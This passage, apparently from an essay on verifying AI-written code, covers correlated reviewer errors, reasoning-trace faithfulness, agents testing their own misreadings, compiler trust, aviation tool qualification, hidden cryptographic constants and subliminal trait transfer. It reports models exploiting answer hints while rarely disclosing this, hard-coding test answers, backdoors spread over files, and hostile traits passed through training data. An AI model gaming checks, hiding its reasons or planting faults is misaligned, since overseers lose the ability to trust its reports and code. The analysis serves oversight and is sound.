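Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

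Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, whereas a group of three failed on 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. So different models fail together less often than copies of one model do, but still far too often to count as independent.

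### Measuring shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at mistakes in answering multiple-choice questions. Their starting point is a simple measure of how far two models agree beyond chance. If each answers 90% of the questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree, in the sense of being right or wrong together, on 82%. The measure is

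k = (observed agreement − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always fail together. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

The simple version is enough for the two reviewers. If each misses 10% of faults, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × k:

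| k | Faults that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these studies is about code, and most of the models they tested are now old.

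Reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same faults more often than their individual miss rates suggest. In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that this happens when some cases are harder than others. Suppose that finding one fault in ten requires knowledge of the project that isn't in the code, and that each of two reviewers misses 55% of these faults but only 5% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers miss 3.25% of all faults, more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

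Model reviewers also have a lot in common, since they learn from much of the same text and see the same specification and comments. When Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts on each design, all five agreed 93% to 94% of the time, and majority voting did not improve the results. In the pull-request test with 1,000 bugs, pooling reviews from three different models helped GPT-5.6 Sol slightly less than pooling three of its own reviews.

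The whole-project search gives the clearest evidence that models tend to miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and measured how often other models found each bug. Other models found a bug 87% of the time if all nine runs had found it, and 5% of the time if none had. A second model is therefore least likely to catch the bugs that the first one consistently misses, which are the ones people most need it to catch.

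Similarity between models can also bias a reviewer's verdict. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers by other models without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Melo warns that in software agents, a critic built on the same model as the author may miss the same mistakes, so their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

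A different kind of check avoids shared mistakes better than another reader does. Two language models might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A solver or a random test generator has its own faults, but there is no reason to expect it to make that mistake.

### When the author explains itself

The model that wrote a program can also describe it in comments, design notes, or a *reasoning trace*, the text many models write while working towards an answer. If these accounts were reliable, people could learn from them why the heater's band is 0.37 degrees.

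In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer, and checked whether the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning traces when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, models learned to get high scores by choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They did so almost every time, but in most versions they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of their traces.

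Later that year, METR found that traces were much more informative when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing. This suggests that a trace is more likely to reveal an elaborate plan, such as a backdoor spread over several files, than the reason for choosing a number like 0.37, which a model can do without writing out any reasoning.

The timing of an explanation matters too. Mahmud's models originally gave their verdict on a chip design before their reason. In 15 of the responses, a model gave one verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite one. Putting the reason first raised the accuracy of three of the weaker models by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling the models to trace the design step by step didn't help when the verdict still came first. So reasoning can affect a decision that comes after it, but a comment that a model adds to finished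 code can't have influenced that code.

This may also explain why Jin and Chen found that asking for explanations and corrections led older models to reject correct programs more often. Those models had to answer yes or no before explaining, so the prompt pushed them to find a fault without letting them reason first.

A model's explanation can be right even when the process behind it is obscure. Mahmud checked the reasons models gave when they correctly rejected a faulty design, and found that they had named the real defect in 94% of cases. The exceptions came mostly from the weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. These models were reviewing other models' designs, and there seems to be little comparable evidence on how well models explain their own code.

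An author's explanation can also mislead the reviewer. In one pull request that Yang and colleagues used, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. The code didn't do it, but every model approved the faulty line. The agents could have run the code, but they did so in only about 8% of their steps. Someone could try to hide a fault from a model by writing a confident comment.

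It makes sense, then, to treat an explanation as a list of claims and to check the ones that can be checked. Suppose the heating controller came with these notes:

| Claim in the notes | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The heater is never on above 30 degrees | Prove it from the code |
| The thermometer jitters by about 0.3 degrees | Measure the thermometer |
| A narrower band would switch the heater more often | Run both versions in the simulated house |
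| The band is 0.37 because of the jitter | No check on the program can settle this |
| The program has no other purpose | Easy to see in ten lines, very hard in ten thousand |

The first three claims are useful whoever made them, and the model saved people the trouble of thinking of them. An engineer who wants to install the controller doesn't need the fourth, because if the thermometer does jitter by 0.3 degrees, a band of 0.37 makes sense whether or not the jitter was the reason for choosing it.

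Melo adds that a model proposing a change should state the assumptions a developer has to confirm, for example that no other part of a payment program sends a refund request without a payer. The developer can search the rest of the program for such a request, or add a line that stops the program if one arrives. The LINT score tests a whole explanation by having another model rebuild the program from it.

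The same applies to reasoning traces. If a trace includes a plan to hard-code the expected test answers, a reader can look for them in the code. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is another clean report from an opaque model, so it gives the reader nothing specific to check.

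## When does it matter what wrote the program?

How far a clean report should reassure people depends partly on how worried they had reason to be beforehand. *Bayes's rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. For a report on hidden faults it takes this form:

odds of a fault after a clean report = odds before × (chance of a clean report if there is a fault ÷ chance of a clean report if there is none)

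Suppose an inspection misses one hidden fault in ten and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then multiplies the odds of a hidden fault by 0.1, whatever the odds were before. The table shows the chance that a program contains a hidden fault after a clean report, for a generator that puts one in 1 program in 1,000 and for a generator that puts one in 1 program in 10.

| Faults that the check misses | Generator hides a fault in 1 program in 1,000 | Generator hides a fault in 1 program in 10 |
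|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.011% |
| None | 0 | 0 |

After the same clean inspection, one program is about 110 times as likely as the other to have a fault. To reduce that program's chance of a fault to 0.01%, the inspectors would have to miss no more than about 1 fault in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10.

In the bottom row, as with a proof-checker, it makes no difference what wrote the program, but only for the faults that the check covers. The proof that the heating controller never heats a room above 30 degrees holds for any author, including a malicious one. It doesn't show whether the controller wastes fuel, so the owner could reasonably ignore what wrote the program when considering overheating but care about it when considering fuel. The bottom row also describes an ideal check, which never passes a faulty program. The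 steel mill's audit tool reported 63 false proofs, and if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a proof tool would pass a faulty program, its users are in the row above.

The percentages describe what people know about a file, so they are consistent with the fact that identical files behave identically. If an engineer discovered that a file from a disreputable source matched one from a trusted source character for character, she should have the same opinion of both, based on everything she knew about either. Provenance is a substitute for knowing everything about the text, so it becomes less useful as people learn more about the text.

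The table's percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for how often a language model hides a fault on purpose. People can still tell whether a fact about a program's history should raise or lower their doubt about the program. A long record of success on similar tasks lowers it. A search that discarded a million wrong candidates raises it, and so does a prompt that someone with something to gain could have edited.

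### Who wrote the tests

It also matters where the evidence about a program came from. Suppose an owner tells a coding agent "never heat above 30 degrees", meaning the room temperature, but the agent thinks this refers to the target temperature. It writes a controller that refuses targets above 30, then writes tests that confirm this. The tests are certain to pass whether or not the agent misread the instruction, so by Bayes's rule, a pass doesn't change the odds that it did.

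Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe this problem and also note that an agent can implement the specification correctly and still test only the behaviour it thought of. They planted 46 faults in three services that keep track of data between requests, then compared the agent's own tests with those of verifiers that worked in a fresh context and had not helped build the program. The verifiers detected more of the faults. They also exposed ambiguities in the specification, though they occasionally expected the wrong behaviour.

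A verifier from a different AI company didn't catch any more faults. In this experiment, it mattered whether the verifier had seen the builder's work, but not which model it was. The experiment was small, and the agent's original programs were correct, so it shows little about misreadings. An earlier pilot on 20 short programming tasks also showed little, because the agent solved 19 of them and left almost no faults to detect.

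Sion and April recommend that the verifier write its first tests from the specification before it sees the code. They also recommend hiding those tests from the builder and giving it only examples of failing inputs, for the same reason that developers should hide held-out tests from a search.

### The tools between the text and the machine

People read source code, but computers run what other software produces from it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) concludes that reading a program's source cannot establish what will run if the tools that process it are untrusted. It therefore also matters where those tools came from, even for a ten-line controller that everyone understands.

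Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a way to check a compiler. Suppose its makers publish both the source code and a ready-to-run file, which they say they produced by having the compiler compile itself. To check this:

1. Compile the published source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source describes, although its machine code will look different because a different compiler produced it.
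2. Use that result to compile the published source again.
3. Compare the new file with the one that the makers distribute, bit by bit.

If the two files match, the distributed compiler corresponds to its source, and people can then inspect the source. The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the file.

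The unrelated compiler can be slow, badly written or untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it compiles this one program correctly and hasn't been tampered with in a matching way. An accidental bug in it would normally cause a mismatch, which would be a false alarm rather than false reassurance. Wheeler (2009) formally proved the method in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* and demonstrated it on three compilers, including GCC.

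A commenter on LWN.net doubted that different compilers have independent authors. Wheeler (2013) replied in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* that different people write most of them, and that anyone still worried could write their own. Writing a compiler used to take a lot of work, but Carlini's cost less than $20,000. In principle, a compiler written by an opaque model could serve as the unrelated compiler in DDC, as long as it wasn't built with the suspect compiler.

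*Bootstrappable builds* deal with the same problem by starting from almost nothing. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so building one requires an earlier version as a ready-made file that hardly anyone can read. A bootstrappable build begins with a program small enough for people to examine in full. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, use that tool to build a simple C compiler, and continue until they reach a modern one. Since 2022 the Linux distribution Guix has been able to start from a 357-byte file. People can inspect the source code for every later step, but they still have to trust the hardware and whatever system runs the first step.

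### Tools that write aircraft software

For decades, aviation regulators have had to consider where code comes from, because aircraft developers use tools to write and check some of it. The main standard is DO-178C (2011), and its companion, DO-330, covers tools. The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts compliance with them as one way to get airborne software approved, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

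*Tool qualification* is a formal demonstration that a tool is reliable enough for its job. Developers need it only when a tool replaces or reduces work that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. This rule fits the table above, since people need to know about the generator only to the extent that their checks might miss something.

The required level depends on how bad a failure would be and on what the tool does. Level 1 is the strictest and level 5 the most lenient:

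| Possible result of a software failure | Tool that could put an error into the software | Tool that could only fail to notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Hazardous | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Major | 3 | 5 |
| Minor | 4 | 5 |

(In the last column, level 4 applies when developers use the tool's results to justify skipping other work.)

A language model that writes flight-control code faces much stricter requirements than one that reviews it. This makes sense because a model that writes code badly adds faults that others have to find, while reviewing it badly does no harm if the other checks continue.

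*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) concludes that a language model writing such code would need the strictest kind of qualification, and that developers would have to repeat this long and expensive process for each new version. Models change every few months, so a model could be out of date before it qualified.

Regulators haven't yet published rules specifically for language models that write airborne code. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) stated a general principle for AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA is now moving towards requirements for each area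 of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

Tests by the agent that wrote the code wouldn't satisfy "independently", and "fully" is harder to satisfy. ELISA (2026), a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, concluded in slides shown at a June workshop that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes, because AI tools give approximate results. But EASA warns in its paper that putting a person in the loop isn't enough by itself. The studies of code review support this warning, since a person who approves a thousand lines in twenty minutes hasn't verified them.

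### Why a compiler is easier to qualify

Hardly anyone reads the code that compilers produce, and some programmers conclude that people will soon stop reading model-written code too. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits disagrees in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), arguing that a compiler's only job is to preserve the meaning of the program it receives, and that a language model doesn't guarantee this. A model can also produce different code each time it gets the same request.

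When asked to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a number, three leading models all gave the obvious answer, `return n + 1`. However, C stores an ordinary integer in a fixed number of bits, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when the result is too large to fit, whereas in Python the number gets bigger. None of the models pointed out this difference. The translation is fine for most purposes, but whether it is right depends on what the original programmer expected, which the code doesn't show.

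The engineer mostly emphasizes *determinism*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A developer could remove the randomness from a language model, but it would then repeat the same mistakes. The more important difference seems to be that a compiler's input has a defined meaning, whereas no standard defines the correct program for "write a heating controller". The C standard defines what dividing 3,357,492,005 by 3 should give, so people can show that a compiler got it wrong, as Regehr did with Claude's compiler.

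Determinism does help with qualification, because testers can repeat a test of the tool. A compiler also works from a limited set of language rules, so its past results are a reasonable guide to its next one, whereas requests to a language model can be about anything.

Aircraft developers generally don't qualify their compilers. They run their tests on the compiled program, so the tests can reveal the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's. If developers prefer to verify the output of a tool as predictable as a compiler, they have more reason to verify a language model's.

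### Numbers that might hide something

A compiler also preserves only what its language can express. Trail of Bits gives the example of encryption code, which must run in the same time on every input, or an attacker could learn secrets by timing it. Most languages have no way to state this requirement, so a correct compiler could violate it.

Cryptographers worry about constants for a similar reason. An encryption method can contain a number with a secret weakness that ordinary testing won't reveal, so they prefer designers to derive constants by a simple public rule. The widely used method SHA-256 begins with eight numbers. The first, 1,779,033,703, is the first 32 binary digits after the point in the square root of 2, and the others come from the square roots of the next seven prime numbers. Anyone can recalculate them, and a rule this simple is very unlikely to produce a number with the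 particular weakness a designer wanted.

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG shows what can happen without such a rule. The US standards agency NIST published it in 2006 with two constants whose origin it didn't explain. A year later, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Nobody could tell from the constants whether anyone had done so. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after press reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a weakness in it.

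But unexplained numbers can be harmless. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain the tables of numbers in the encryption standard DES, and many people suspected a deliberately hidden weakness. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack, and the tables turned out to resist it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the attack and kept it secret.

A public rule isn't a complete safeguard either. In 2014 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed that a dishonest designer could try many innocent-looking rules and publish the one that gave a useful constant. This is program search with a hidden scoring criterion, and it could be detected only from a record of the rejected candidates.

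Very little of this applies to the heating controller's 0.37, since anyone can run the controller with every band from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. The owner can then compare the bills and the frequency of switching across all 91 versions. The constant can't conceal any other behaviour, and nobody gains from defeating a heater. An unexplained number deserves more suspicion when it could conceal something and someone could gain from it. A bank's fraud detector might ignore payments between £4,913 and £4,921 because of a quirk in the data it was tuned on, or because someone wanted a gap that only they knew about, and the code would look the same in either case.

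Developers can often avoid the question by choosing the number again. They could set the heater's band to the smallest value that keeps the simulated heater below six starts an hour, and publish the script that finds it. Anyone could then repeat the calculation, and the choice would no longer depend on the model's 0.37. Herrmann and Pallez did something like this when they replaced c14's formula with two thresholds and searched for the best pair. The developers should settle on the rule before they see which number it gives, because a model asked for a rule that justifies 0.37 will probably find one.

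For encryption itself the safest course is to use published methods and not let a search invent constants at all.

### Code as training data

Developers also train language models on code, some of which other models wrote. The model that wrote the code can then pass on some of its characteristics to the new model through the text.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers in the right format and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on them. The lists never mentioned an animal, but when they asked the student for its favourite, its answer was owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

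The effect was similar when the teacher wrote Python code and filters removed anything that referred to the animal. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become generally hostile after training on insecure code. Students trained only on its filtered numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher and student with the same starting weights are so alike that imitating the teacher on any task pushes the student's weights in the teacher's direction. This fits the main limit they found, which is that a teacher generally had no such effect on a student built from a different model. Showing the student the same data in a prompt, instead of training it on them, didn't produce the effect either.

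The effect is also fragile in the openly available models that other researchers can examine. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered number lists per dataset, mainly on a model called Qwen. They used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. The size of that addition, called its rank, made a large difference. With a preference for wolves and the standard instructions that introduce the model as Qwen, they measured how often the student's answers mentioned wolves:

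| Student | Asked with the same instructions as in training | Asked with no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| Rank 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| Rank 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The preference appeared strongly when the researchers trained a small addition of middling rank, but it almost vanished when the instructions changed. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 and none for dolphins in Qwen.

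The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may claim slightly too much. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test whether their explanation holds for those models.

These experiments show that a model can inherit preferences from code it is trained on, but running a program doesn't pass on its author's preferences. The heating controller turns a heater on and off without changing any model's weights. Even in training, the effect depends only on the text, so the student would have changed in the same way if a person had typed the same 10,000 lists.

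The finding still matters to a company that trains the next version of its model on code the current version wrote. Its engineers could read every program, prove each one correct and find nothing wrong, because the trait isn't in what any of the programs do. Inspecting the programs therefore can't replace knowing which model wrote them and under what instructions.

### Changing a program when nobody knows the reasons

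Someone who has to change a program often needs to know why it is written as it is, though someone who installs it may never need to. The engineer at Trail of Bits gives an example from Vendetect, a tool of his that finds copied code. It crashed for one user, who asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that repeatedly calls itself, which can exhaust a Python program's memory, and rewrote it. The tool stopped crashing but no longer produced any output.

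The engineer had written the function months earlier, and at first he found Claude's diagnosis plausible. But he knew that the function worked safely because the kind of input it receives never makes it call itself more than a few times, a fact that was not in the code. The bug actually came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which his Mac treated as the same name.

This is one story about a model from 2025, and a new human colleague could have made the same mistake. But the function's author was available and remembered the reason. If a model had written the function, there might have been nobody to ask who remembered the reason. Someone could ask the model, but it would have no memory of writing the code.

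Tests should protect a program from this kind of damage, and they did reveal that Claude's change had broken Vendetect. But Sion and April's result suggests a weakness in tests written by the program's own author. Their agents wrote correct programs whose tests missed some subtle interactions between features, so someone could later break one of those interactions and still see every test pass.

Aviation certification partly addresses this by requiring developers to trace everything the software does to a documented requirement and test it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. If this applied to the heating controller, someone would have to document a requirement that explains the band, such as "the heater must not start more than six times an hour". Anyone who later changed the number would then know what to preserve, whatever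 the model's reason for choosing 0.37.

Suppose the owner replaces the thermometer with a cheaper one that jitters by 0.6 degrees. An engineer who has the written requirement can try wider bands until the heater meets it. If she instead has a full record of the search, including the simulated house and the scoring rule, she can add the extra jitter to the simulation and run the search again, though the model that proposed 0.37 may have been retired. If she has only the ten lines of Python, she can still see exactly what the controller does, but she would have to work out what the band was protecting, and she might not learn about the wear on the boiler until it failed.
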